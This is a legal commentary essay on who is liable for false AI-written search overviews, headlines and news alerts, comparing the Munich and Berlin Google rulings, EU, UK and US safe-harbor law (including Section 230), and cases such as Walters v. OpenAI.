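Readers also tend to trust an AI answer more when they trust the outlet it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, July 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body. More than 90% trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. The survey also found that 37% did not realize that AI tools can make up information or sources.

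This is a correlation, and the association has licensing deals to promote. People who completely trust a newspaper may also be more trusting in general. Still, if even part of the effect is causal, a false sentence about Nadal is more believable under the BBC's icon than alone, and Apple's summary gains credibility that Apple did nothing to earn. If readers discover the error, the BBC loses credibility.

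Readers' views also matter as evidence, because some legal tests depend on how an average reader understands a display. The BBC's survey is weaker evidence on this point than it may look, because respondents were asked who should be responsible, not who wrote the text. The 23% who wanted the outlet to answer for the error accepted that an AI summary had caused it, so they were not confused about authorship. A survey meant for a court would have to show people the actual alert or card and ask whose statement it was.

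An outlet that complains about the use of its name wants to show that readers think the outlet wrote the text. But someone in Nadal's position who sues the platform is generally better off if readers understand that the platform wrote it, so Apple or Google could use the outlet's survey of readers against that person.

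## When rewritten text counts as the platform's own statement

In the spring of 2026, two German courts ruled four days apart on text that Google's AI had written for its search pages. The Munich court held that the text was Google's own statement, while the Berlin court, in a case about perfume, held that Google had not adopted the text as its own. The difference matters because companies are generally liable for their own statements as soon as they publish them, but for other people's statements only after someone reports a problem, if at all.

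### Direct and indirect interferers

German law lets people demand that an "interferer" (*Störer*) stop infringing their rights. They don't have to show that the interferer was careless, but they can get only an order to stop, not money. In LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) distinguished two kinds of interferer. A direct interferer causes the infringement by its own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to someone else's infringement, and is responsible only if it had the legal power to prevent that infringement.

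A newspaper is a direct interferer for what its staff write, and a search engine that links to a defamatory page is at most an indirect one. Websites that show other people's material as if it were their own are harder to classify. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has held that a site adopts such material if it visibly accepts responsibility for the content. Judges decide this by asking how a reasonable average user would see the whole display, and are supposed to be cautious about finding that a site has adopted someone else's words.

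The Federal Court of Justice had already applied these ideas to Google twice. In 2018 it held that Google was not a direct interferer for pages in its search results. It reasoned that people cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and a duty to check every page in advance would threaten the search engines' existence. Google also has no contact with the people who write the pages and usually cannot investigate what they write. It therefore has to act only when a specific notice alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a German law firm's commentary, gives child pornography as an example of such a violation.

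The 2013 ruling was about autocomplete, which suggests further words as someone types a search. The court held Google responsible in principle, because Google's own software had generated the word combinations and offered them to users. But Google had to act only after it learned that a suggestion might violate someone's rights. So Google may be entitled to wait for a complaint even when the text is its own content.

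### Two publishers and another company's scam

A Munich publishing house with 12 imprints sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed that name into Google, autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On January 20, 2026, a search for both words produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices and linked it to subscription traps, debt collection and frequent name changes. It then listed the features of the supposed scam, suggested ways to resist it and advised readers to be extremely careful. Six days later, a new version added a claim about surprise bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

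The AI had mixed up different companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers. The publishing house sued together with its subsidiary, which publishes as GeraMond and also appeared in the first overview. They submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the companies the AI had linked them to.

Their lawyers had complained to Google on February 2, by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that email address and referred them to a web form, which they filled in. On February 10, a search still produced a text similar in its main points. On February 24, Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different, and some expressly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning.

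Google relied mainly on the 2018 ruling. It argued that it only ran a search engine, which displayed other people's information automatically, and that it had to act only on obvious violations. It said the complaint had not shown one, because Google could not know whether the publishers had links to the other companies and the complaint did not explain why the remaining claims were false. It also pointed to bad customer reviews describing unfriendly service and paid subscriptions that never arrived. At the hearing on April 23, its lawyers added that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links.

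If the 2018 rule applied, this was a serious defense, because an outsider usually can't tell at first glance whether two companies belong together. Much therefore depended on whether the court treated the overview like a list of search results.

### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

LG München I relied above all on statements in the AI text that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of constantly changing their names. Google's AI had also gone beyond listing results by answering the search with a "Yes", arranging the material under its own headings and giving advice. Google had introduced this AI, and only Google could influence how its algorithms worked.

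The judges explained why the reasons for the 2018 ruling did not apply. Google may be unable to investigate a stranger's website, but it can compare its own text with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The court mentioned control mechanisms, so it probably did not expect Google's staff to read every overview. The internet also does not depend on AI Overviews, because the list of links already makes it usable. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

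The court accepted that readers could check the links, and that many may know they should, but it held Google responsible by analogy with press law. German courts protect people against a false statement on a newspaper's front page, even if the article inside would correct it, as long as the front page makes a complete statement by itself. They have extended this protection to short previews on websites and in apps. The court considered an AI Overview equally complete, and it found no hint in the two Overviews at issue that they might be unreliable. It added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

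A clearer warning could weaken this part of the reasoning. TCI Law reports that overviews now end with a small gray note that AI responses may include mistakes, but it is unclear whether the note was there in January. The firm suggests a prominent notice at the top. This would give readers a reason to check the text, but it would not change who wrote it or who could have checked it first.

The judges also worried that some people would have no one to hold responsible. If an AI Overview falsely accuses someone, that person cannot sue the linked websites, because they never made the accusation. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, that person could not stop Google from showing a less obvious falsehood.

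This gap is a good reason to make Google look into complaints about violations that are not obvious. It is a much weaker reason to hold Google liable before anyone complains, because a person who can complain and get a proper check already has a remedy. The court said a duty to check might arise only after someone points out a possible violation, but it left the question open because the publishers had already done so by email and through the web form. The judges called Google a direct interferer, which would normally make it liable without notice, but their result did not depend on this. A platform sued over a false AI text that nobody had reported could still argue that it is liable only after notice.

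Unlike the invented connections, some of the accusations may have come from customer reviews, such as the one that the shop did not unlock digital content customers had paid for. The court held that Google had adopted these too, because it had put them in words the reviews did not use. On this reasoning, a platform can make a claim its own merely by rewording it, at least when the new wording appears as the platform's answer. This part of the ruling is the most relevant to replaced headlines and summarized alerts.

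Since the overviews were Google's own content, the court also denied Google the safe harbor that EU law gives to hosting services.

### What the publishers won and lost

The court banned Google from asserting or spreading eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and did not limit the ban to Germany. Google argued that the texts had disappeared, but the court replied that the algorithms might produce them again. Google could have removed that risk by promising to pay a penalty for any repetition, but it had not.

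Google had to prove any verifiable claim that damaged the publishers' reputation, and reviews by unknown customers did not prove such claims. The accusation of dubious practices counted as an opinion, which German law protects even when the reasons for it are poor. Google still lost because the opinion rested on an invented connection. The court also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it, so it did not express anyone's conviction. Other platforms that publish AI text in Germany could face the same argument.

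The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first was to ban the AI's statement that they worked with a certain debt collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers' sworn statement did not cover it. The second was to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court found that this claim appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. That looks like a mistake, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, seems to end with almost exactly those words.

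Google has to pay 80% of the court's costs. The decision is provisional, as TCI Law points out, because the court made it in fast-track proceedings and a full trial can follow.

### The Berlin perfume case

LG Berlin II (2026), decided on June 1 (52 O 62/26 eV), was about "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate well-known ones. When users asked for twins of a particular brand, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode (a chatbot-like part of Google Search) named imitations and linked to their sellers. Above some overviews, Google showed ads for both the originals and the imitations. A company in the group that makes the original perfumes argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

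EU trademark law applies only to a company that actively uses a mark, controls that use, and makes it part of its own commercial communication. According to the EU's Court of Justice, Google does not itself use a mark when it lets advertisers pay to appear in searches for that mark. An online shop that also hosts other sellers may be using the mark if an average user could think the shop itself sells the goods. The Berlin judges thought nobody would believe that a search engine itself sells perfume.

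The judges also considered whose text the overview was, although they did not need to do so to decide the case. They held that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user sees the overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. In their view, the many links made this clear and Google did not need to distance itself from the text. They also held that Google had no determining influence on the answer, which depended on what other people had published.

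The unfair competition claim failed because only a competitor can bring one. A perfume company and a search engine do not compete, and Google received no payment for the links in the AI text. The court saw any benefit to the makers of imitations as a side effect.

The perfume company had expressly said that its case was not about whether Google did nothing after learning of other people's violations. The Berlin judges therefore did not decide what Google must do after a complaint, which is a large part of the Munich case.

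### Whether the two rulings conflict

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, treats the rulings as two competing views and prefers the one from Berlin. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), from another firm, says they do not necessarily contradict each other. It notes that the perfume texts largely kept to what the linked pages said, while the Munich texts made new accusations and gave advice.

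The two results are compatible. Google can make its own statement comparing two perfumes without using either brand to promote its business, just as a magazine can. So the Berlin court did not need to decide whether the text was Google's, and the Munich court had no trademark to consider.

The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the courts disagreed about who controls the text. The Berlin court's account works for faithful summaries but not for invented ones. No third party had published that Verlagshaus24 was connected with the dubious companies, so other people's publications cannot have determined that answer. Even for faithful summaries, Google's software selects and combines the sources. The Berlin judges had to distinguish *Ortlieb I*, a 2018 Federal Court of Justice ruling on a website's internal search engine. In that case, the operator counted as using the trademarks partly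 because it had software choose the results from customers' behavior, so automation alone evidently does not remove an operator's control.

The courts also disagreed about readers. The Berlin judges assumed a user who knows that an AI is summarizing other people's pages, while the Munich judges assumed one who reads the answer and moves on. Both are probably right about some people, and neither court relied on a survey. Many British adults say they completely trust AI summaries, so readers who move on cannot be rare. But even a user who understands that the AI is summarizing may not know that a particular sentence appears in none of the sources.

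### Appeals, other rulings and criticism

Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false* (2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling on allegations of false* (So, 2026) quotes Google's statement that the case is about "specific and narrow errors, not the foundational way AI Overviews displays web content". This describes the facts fairly, but the court's argument about rewording would cover many overviews without such errors.

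In Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the Munich decision appears as one of several German rulings that are converging on the same answer. Three others support this view to different degrees:

- In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could violate competition law. It dismissed the case, which a surgeon had brought, because the overview turned out not to be false, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.
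- Later that month a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's reputation and private life, to a chatbot's invention.
- In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law, and it allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

"Converging" is a little strong, since the Frankfurt plaintiff lost and Vetrugno does not discuss the Berlin decision. But the appeal from Hamm could let the highest civil court address the question. Copyright law offers some support too. According to a headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's publication of a ruling on a language model, the model's operator, not the user, is liable for infringing outputs when the user's prompt was simple. An appeal against that ruling is pending.

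A later case from Aachen resembles the one from Munich. On August 28, 2026, a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital learned that AI Mode was giving false answers to people who searched for his name together with the German word for being released from one's duties. It attributed to him another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and labor court cases. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's warning on September 15 did not help. The Aachen court then banned the false answers and held Google responsible as an interferer, according to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). The doctor, like the Munich publishers, had complained before he sued, so neither case shows what happens when nobody has complained.

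In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The Munich judges instead asked what a text conveys to an ordinary reader who does not check it, so one journalist's disbelief would not have settled the matter under their approach.

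German lawyers have mainly criticized the Munich decision for its consequences. TCI Law accepts that the AI belongs to Google's own sphere of responsibility, but finds it surprising that the notice rule should not apply when the "third party" is an AI. It asks how Google could prevent false statements that nobody has reported. The safest method would be an AI that never writes anything negative about anyone, but such an AI would be useless to someone checking whether an email is a fraud. This is a good argument for keeping a notice rule, which the Munich court did not rule out. The argument does not help a platform that keeps showing the text after receiving a specific complaint.

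Grünecker asks why a search engine should become responsible merely because it presents information in sentences, when it has always sorted and arranged information automatically. The best answer is that a sentence can contain a claim that no source made, whereas a ranked list of links generally can't. The firm also points out that an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content does not treat everything a model writes as written by its developer. But that code was not written to decide who must stop a false accusation.

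### When the text appears under an outlet's name

Both courts dealt with text that Google showed as its own AI feature. But when Apple put a false line about Rafael Nadal under the BBC's icon, or Google put "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" above a story from Tom's Hardware, readers had good reason to think the outlet had written the text. No court seems to have decided such a case under the German rules on interferers. The table applies the Munich court's reasoning to these two examples, as if German law governed both.

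| Munich reason | Apple's alert about Nadal | Google's headline about Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The text makes a claim that its source did not make | Yes: the BBC's story was probably about another player | Yes: the story mentioned no scam |
| The platform controls the system | Yes, and the BBC could not keep its alerts out | Yes, including the length of the headline |
| The platform can compare the text with its source | Only on the phone, as the summary is written | Yes, since Google has the article |
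| People can use the service without the feature | Yes: Apple switched it off for months | Yes: Google could show the outlet's own headline |
| The text is complete in itself | Yes | Mostly, though four words leave room for doubt |
| The person described could not sue the source for it | Yes: the BBC did not write it | Yes: Tom's Hardware did not write it |

Nearly every factor suggests that the rewritten text is the platform's own statement. The comparison with front pages fits better here than in the Munich case, because these texts are headlines and alerts. But the test for adopted content is whether the platform has visibly accepted responsibility, and a reader who sees the BBC's icon will think that the BBC has. If this test decided the matter, Apple would be safer the more completely it hid its part in the text. The Berlin court's approach would help Apple still more, since that court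 asked whether a company presents content as its own.

This result would be absurd, and the law does not seem to require it. The adoption test is for deciding when a platform becomes responsible for someone else's words. The words about Nadal were never the BBC's, so there was nothing for Apple to adopt. Apple's software wrote the line and its product displayed it, so Apple fits the general definition of a direct interferer as one who causes an infringement by its own conduct. The Munich judges mentioned the average user before they called the overview Google's own statement, but they relied mostly on how the text was produced, which an outlet's icon does not change.

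The reader's impression still matters, because German courts interpret a statement as a sensible audience would understand it in its visible context. Such an audience would take the alert to mean that the BBC was reporting that Nadal had come out as gay, which is a false claim about Nadal. The icon therefore affects both what the alert means and how readily people believe it, but it need not affect who must answer for it.

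A platform has a better defense when it faithfully repeats an outlet's own mistake. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a doctor was convicted and Google shortens the headline without changing its meaning, the claim is the newspaper's, readers see the newspaper's name, and the doctor can get a remedy by suing the newspaper. The Munich court's passage on reworded reviews would still allow a claim against Google. But that passage concerned text that readers saw as Google's answer, and the court might not extend it to a headline that readers attribute to the newspaper. In a combined headline, judges might have to separate what came from an outlet from what the AI added.

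Google defends its Discover headlines by saying that they draw on a range of sites. This defense may help against an outlet that complains about its altered work, but it could also make the headlines count as Google's own statements. A new statement that combines several websites is very close to what the Munich court described when it held Google responsible.

Notices on these texts can either strengthen or weaken the case against the platform. The label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" identifies the writer, which makes it easier to treat the line as Apple's statement even under a test based on who readers think is speaking. Apple's warning to verify the information gives readers a reason to check, which weakens the comparison with front pages. Google can hardly rely on its hidden notice in Discover against someone whom the headline falsely describes. If courts gave great weight to who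 appears to be speaking, a platform that labeled its text clearly would be worse off than one that did not, which is a strong reason to look first at who wrote the text.

Apple's best argument is probably that it may be unable to check a summary after a complaint, because by then the summary may be gone from the only phone that showed it. The Munich court thought that Google could compare an overview with its sources after a complaint. But Apple could build a check into the phone that compares each summary with the original alerts before displaying it, and a court that followed the Munich judges would probably ask why Apple had not done so. For a single alert that nobody could have reported in time, the outcome would depend on whether liability begins before anyone complains, which the Munich judges left open.

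## Legal protection for intermediaries, and how rewriting can forfeit it

A platform that would otherwise be liable for a false headline may have a defense. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have safe harbors, rules that shield online services from liability for material that other people supply. Legislators wrote the original versions between 1996 and 2002, with internet providers, web hosts and message boards in mind. AI summaries rewrite other people's words, which those businesses mostly left unchanged.

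The Munich court refused Google the European protection for intermediaries because it considered AI Overviews Google's own content. Replaced headlines and summarized alerts are harder cases because they start from something an outlet published.

### The European exemptions

Articles 4 to 6 of the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022, set out three exemptions, which the EU took over almost unchanged from a directive of 2000:

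- Article 4 covers transmission, as when a mobile network carries a message. The provider is not liable if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information.
- Article 5 covers caching, the automatic and temporary storage of copies to speed up delivery. The provider must not modify the information, must respect the source's conditions on access and the usual rules on updating, and must not interfere with the accepted ways of measuring use. It must also act quickly to remove its copy once it knows that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.
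- Article 6 covers hosting, the storage of information that a user of the service supplied, at that user's request. The host is not liable while it does not know of the illegal content, or if it acts quickly once it does. Against a claim for damages, it also loses protection if it knows facts that make the illegality apparent.

All three exemptions still allow courts to order a protected service to end an infringement, so they matter most when someone seeks money from the service.

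Apple's alerts show how narrow Article 4 is. When the BBC sends an alert, Apple's servers pass it on to phones, and Article 4 probably covers that delivery. The regulation's preamble allows technical changes in transit that leave the integrity of the information intact, so Apple can compress or encrypt the data. But Apple's AI shortens the message itself, and its Mangione summary did not leave the BBC's information intact. Apple can therefore have full protection for the original alert and none for the summary shown in front of it. Article 5 does not help a platform either, because a new headline is not a copy of the old one.

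Article 6 looks more promising because it does not forbid modification, but it requires the host to be storing what a user supplied. PCMag supplied its article on drones to the web, and perhaps to Google, but it never supplied the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" or asked Google to store it. Google could argue that the headline only presents PCMag's article. That argument is plausible if the headline repeats what the article reported, but weak if it makes a new claim.

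The preamble also excludes information that comes from the service provider itself, including information developed under its own editorial responsibility. Editorial responsibility is only one example of the exclusion, which mainly concerns who supplied the information. A platform therefore probably gains little by arguing that nobody has editorial responsibility because none of its staff decides what the AI publishes.

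### Why courts ask whether the service was neutral

In *Google France* (2010), a case about search advertising, the EU's Court of Justice held that the hosting exemption depends on whether the service's role is neutral. A neutral service's conduct is merely technical, automatic and passive, so that it neither knows nor controls what it stores. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court applied this test to a marketplace. eBay would lose the exemption for offers it had promoted or helped sellers present better.

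Holding a web host responsible for pages it has never seen makes little sense, and requiring it to inspect everything in advance would make hosting very expensive. But a company that has shaped a particular text has already had a chance to check it.

In the *YouTube* and *Cyando* cases (2021), the Court of Justice held that YouTube did not become an active participant merely because its software indexed videos and recommended them to viewers. Google could argue that its headline software is equally automatic and that no employee knew what it had written. But the neutrality test depends on knowledge or control, and a company can control a text that none of its staff has read. Google's software chooses the words of a headline, whereas YouTube's recommended videos without changing them. However, the Berlin judges in the perfume case thought that other people's publications determine what an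 AI Overview contains, and a court that shared this view might find AI Overviews neutral.

If a platform loses the exemption, national law decides whether it is liable. Losing the exemption would therefore not settle whether the platform must answer for a false text before anyone complains, a question the Munich judges left open.

Data protection law can also make the hosting exemption irrelevant. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice held that a Romanian marketplace was jointly responsible for processing a woman's personal data in an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented her as offering sexual services. It also held that the marketplace could not use the exemption to escape its data protection duties. Apple's false line about Rafael Nadal concerned his sexual orientation, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data. A platform that writes such a line itself would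 struggle to argue that it has fewer duties than a marketplace that published someone else's advertisement.

### The United Kingdom

When the UK left the EU, it kept the older European rules in its Electronic Commerce Regulations of 2002. Their hosting rule, like Article 6, covers information that a user of the service provided, and protects the host against damages but not against an order to stop.

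English defamation law adds two defenses. The Defamation Act 1996 protects someone who is not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication. The Defamation Act 2013 protects a website operator that shows it did not post the statement. The operator can lose this defense if a claimant who cannot identify the poster complains and the operator fails to follow a set procedure.

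Neither defense suits AI text well. The 2013 defense assumes that someone else posted the statement, but only Google posted Google's headline. The 1996 Act defines the author as the originator of the statement, and the originator of the false alert about Nadal was either Apple or nobody, since the BBC's story was about another player.

A platform's best English precedent is *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009). A training company sued Google over a search snippet that linked its courses to the word "scam". The judge held that Google had not published the snippet, because its software had assembled it without human input in response to the user's search. AI headlines also appear without human input, so a platform can argue that the same rule applies. But the snippet's words came from an internet forum, and the company could in principle sue the person who posted them.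 English courts do not seem to have decided whether the reasoning extends to a sentence that the software composed itself.

### Section 230

The American rule gives much stronger protection where it applies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. The defendant must therefore show that it runs or uses such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else.

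The service keeps this protection after someone complains, unlike a European host. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court protected the internet company AOL even though the plaintiff had repeatedly told it that messages about him were false. Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law, so it does not block an outlet's trademark claim.

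For AI text, the main problem is the requirement that someone else supplied the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". The words "in part" mean that an outlet and a platform can both be content providers for the same text. Congress did not define "development", and nearly every website does something that might count, such as sorting, formatting or cutting content.

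The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, gave the leading interpretation in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people with spare rooms to people who needed one. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus whom they would live with. Two fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The site was therefore responsible for its questions and for the answers it required, but not for what users wrote in an open comments box.

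The judges also said that a website that corrects spelling or trims a message for length keeps its protection if the edits are unrelated to what makes the message unlawful. In their example, a user writes that a named person did not steal an artwork, and the website deletes the word "not". Section 230 does not protect the website in that case, because its edit turned an innocent message into a libel.

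Roommates.com still won the case after losing the protection, because the same court decided in 2012 that housing discrimination law does not apply to choosing a roommate.

### Trimming and summarizing

Two later appeals show how much shortening a text can change its meaning. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Tennessee man, Colin O'Kroley, sought $19.2 trillion after he searched for his own name and found a result containing the words "indecency with a child", followed by the name of a case he had brought. He had never faced such an accusation. His case and a stranger's criminal case appeared next to each other in a collection of Texas decisions, and Google's snippet had joined the end of one to the start of the other.

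The court ruled for Google. Google's software had made small changes, such as removing spaces and altering the font, and Google had left the result up after the plaintiff complained. The judges regarded these as ordinary editorial functions and did not think Google had materially contributed to whatever was unlawful in the text.

*Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022) had the opposite outcome. The defendant ran a website that collected public records, including criminal records, and sold reports to customers such as employers. The plaintiffs sued under federal credit reporting law, which requires reasonable procedures to make reports accurate. They alleged that the company removed details from court records and replaced them with its own summaries. One plaintiff said that a report to a prospective employer had listed charges without revealing that prosecutors had dropped them.

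The appeals court allowed the case to continue, ruling on the complaint rather than on evidence. It held that, if the allegations were true, the company's omissions and summaries had materially contributed to the reports' inaccuracy, which made the company itself an information content provider.

Both plaintiffs complained about a misleading abridgment, so the cases are easier to reconcile on their facts than on principle. In *O'Kroley*, all the words came from the Texas collection, and the software cut them without regard to meaning. In *Henderson*, the company allegedly decided what kinds of detail to leave out and wrote the replacement text. AI headlines are closer to *Henderson*, because a language model selects the main points and rewords them.

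### Three versions of one headline

Suppose a newspaper accurately reports "Fraud charges against surgeon dropped", and a platform shows one of three shorter versions. No court has ruled on exactly these facts, so the table gives the likely results.

| Platform's version | What changed | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fraud charges against surgeon…" | The software cut the last word for length | Probably protected, as in *O'Kroley* | Uncertain: the words are the newspaper's, but the platform altered the headline |
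| "Surgeon faced fraud charges" | The AI reworded the headline and left out how the case ended | Probably not protected, as in *Henderson* | Probably the platform's own information |
| "Surgeon guilty of fraud" | The AI reversed the meaning | Not protected, like the deleted "not" in *Roommates.com* | The platform's own information |

The shortened version deserves more suspicion than *O'Kroley* suggests. Deleting "dropped" does nearly as much damage as deleting "not", and the *Roommates.com* judges allowed trimming only if it was unrelated to the illegality. A platform would reply that its software cuts every long headline at the same point, and that the dots show readers something is missing. This defense is reasonable for a fixed character limit, but it would be much less convincing if a model had chosen which words to drop.

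Rewording by itself should not forfeit protection in the United States. If the newspaper had wrongly reported that the surgeon was convicted, and the platform had written "Surgeon guilty of fraud", the accusation would still have come from the newspaper. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the platform would have changed the style but contributed nothing that made the text defamatory. It could probably leave the headline up even after the surgeon proved it false. A European platform would at best have a host's protection, which ends if it learns of the illegality and does not act quickly.

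The Nadal alert fails under either system, because Apple's software supplied the name that made it false.

### The arguments over AI summaries

The best argument for protecting AI summaries in the United States comes from the text of Section 230. Its definition of an interactive computer service includes providers of software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or that organize, reorganize or translate it, and a summary is a digest. The definition also includes software that runs on the user's own device, so it could cover Apple's phones. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt in 2023 that generative AI tools should have the same protection as search and autocomplete, because they respond to users' requests with material derived from other people's information.

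Section 230 lets a service end a weak case early, before the expensive exchange of evidence. If any rewording could forfeit that protection, a platform might have to defend every faithful summary of a critical article. In an April appeal brief to the Ninth Circuit, Google (2026) warned of "sweeping liability for publishers". The case was about processing payments, not AI, but Google relied on a line of "neutral tools" decisions that it could also use to defend an automatic summary.

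Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, disagree. Both said in 2023 that it does not cover what generative AI creates, since they meant to protect services that host other people's speech. Courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a law passes, but Wyden and Cox's reading closely follows the statutory definition, because a company whose model composes a sentence is responsible "in part" for creating it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, reached a similar conclusion in his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*.

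During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI can produce content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting, and that Section 230 would not protect such content. The Supreme Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. His remark can also support a claim to protection, since a short, faithful news summary might well count as digesting.

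The argument from the word "digest" has a gap, though. The list describes which companies can qualify as interactive computer services, but a qualifying company is protected only for information that someone else provided. In *Henderson*, the defendant lost its protection because of its digest of court records. It is probably better to examine each statement separately, so that a platform keeps its protection for an accusation its source made and loses it for one its AI added. Platforms would lose some early dismissals, since a court would have to compare the two texts, but comparing a headline with a short article takes a few minutes.

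### Rulings and bills in 2025 and 2026

American courts have been deciding AI defamation cases on grounds other than Section 230. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the court refused in July to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's claim over false accusations by Google's chatbots. Google had argued that Starbuck did not properly allege publication, knowledge of falsity or damage. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. Google may be waiting for a case with better facts, such as a summary that repeated a source's error. A ruling that Section 230 does not cover fabricated accusations could hurt it in every later case.

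Appeals courts have disagreed about whether recommendation algorithms are protected. In *M.P. v. Meta* (February 2025), the court that decided *Henderson* held that Facebook was protected when it used an algorithm to recommend other people's posts. In 2024, another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and so were not protected. The case for protecting AI headlines is weaker than the case for protecting recommendations, because a recommended post or video still has an outside author.

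Advertising may produce the next useful precedents, since Meta and others offer advertisers generative AI tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026), in *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies*, write that one advertising lawsuit could make it easier to sue the companies that provide these tools. Unlike the BBC with Apple's summaries, an advertiser asks for the text and can reject it.

Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill in December 2025 to repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. That September, Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones. Repeal would also remove the protection for ordinary websites, so it is a blunt way to deal with AI summaries. A narrower 2023 proposal by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have withdrawn Section 230 protection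 from claims about generative AI. Platforms could cite a failed bill of this kind as a sign that the protection exists, and plaintiffs could reply that Congress had no need to clarify what the definition already provides.

### What a claimant must still prove

Without a safe harbor, a platform is treated like any other defendant. In an American defamation case, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

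Even when Section 230 does not protect a platform, a claim can fail because the claimant cannot show that the statement was false. The headline "Surgeon faced fraud charges" is literally true, so the surgeon would have to show that leaving out the outcome gave readers a false impression. The plaintiffs in *Henderson* had less of this difficulty because credit reporting law requires accurate reports. AI headlines often drop qualifications, so a claimant may establish that the platform is responsible for a headline but find that no court will call it false.

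Proving that another person received the text is difficult when each phone or feed shows something different. In *Starbuck*, Adams accepted an allegation that Google's own AI had produced text saying it gave false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that a model that invents criminal records is not a reliable source on who saw its output. But Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible, and Starbuck also described two people who had approached him about the accusations. He will need better evidence later. Someone who learns of a false Apple alert from a friend's screenshot has that friend as a witness.

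### Fault and disclaimers in Walters

The level of fault a claimant must prove depends on who they are. A public figure must show "actual malice", a misleading term that means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually need only show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

The leading example is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT made up. On May 19, 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence but before trial, Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI for three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

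One reason was that nobody in the position of Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received the answer, could have taken it as fact. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal document. He knew from experience that it sometimes produced fiction, he had accepted terms that mentioned its output could be incorrect, and ChatGPT had told him it could not provide what he wanted.

Walters also failed to show fault. He argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent for offering a system it knew could make mistakes. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault. She also held that Walters was a public figure on the subject of gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer was probably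 false.

The remaining reason was damage. Walters had not shown any loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction before he sued.

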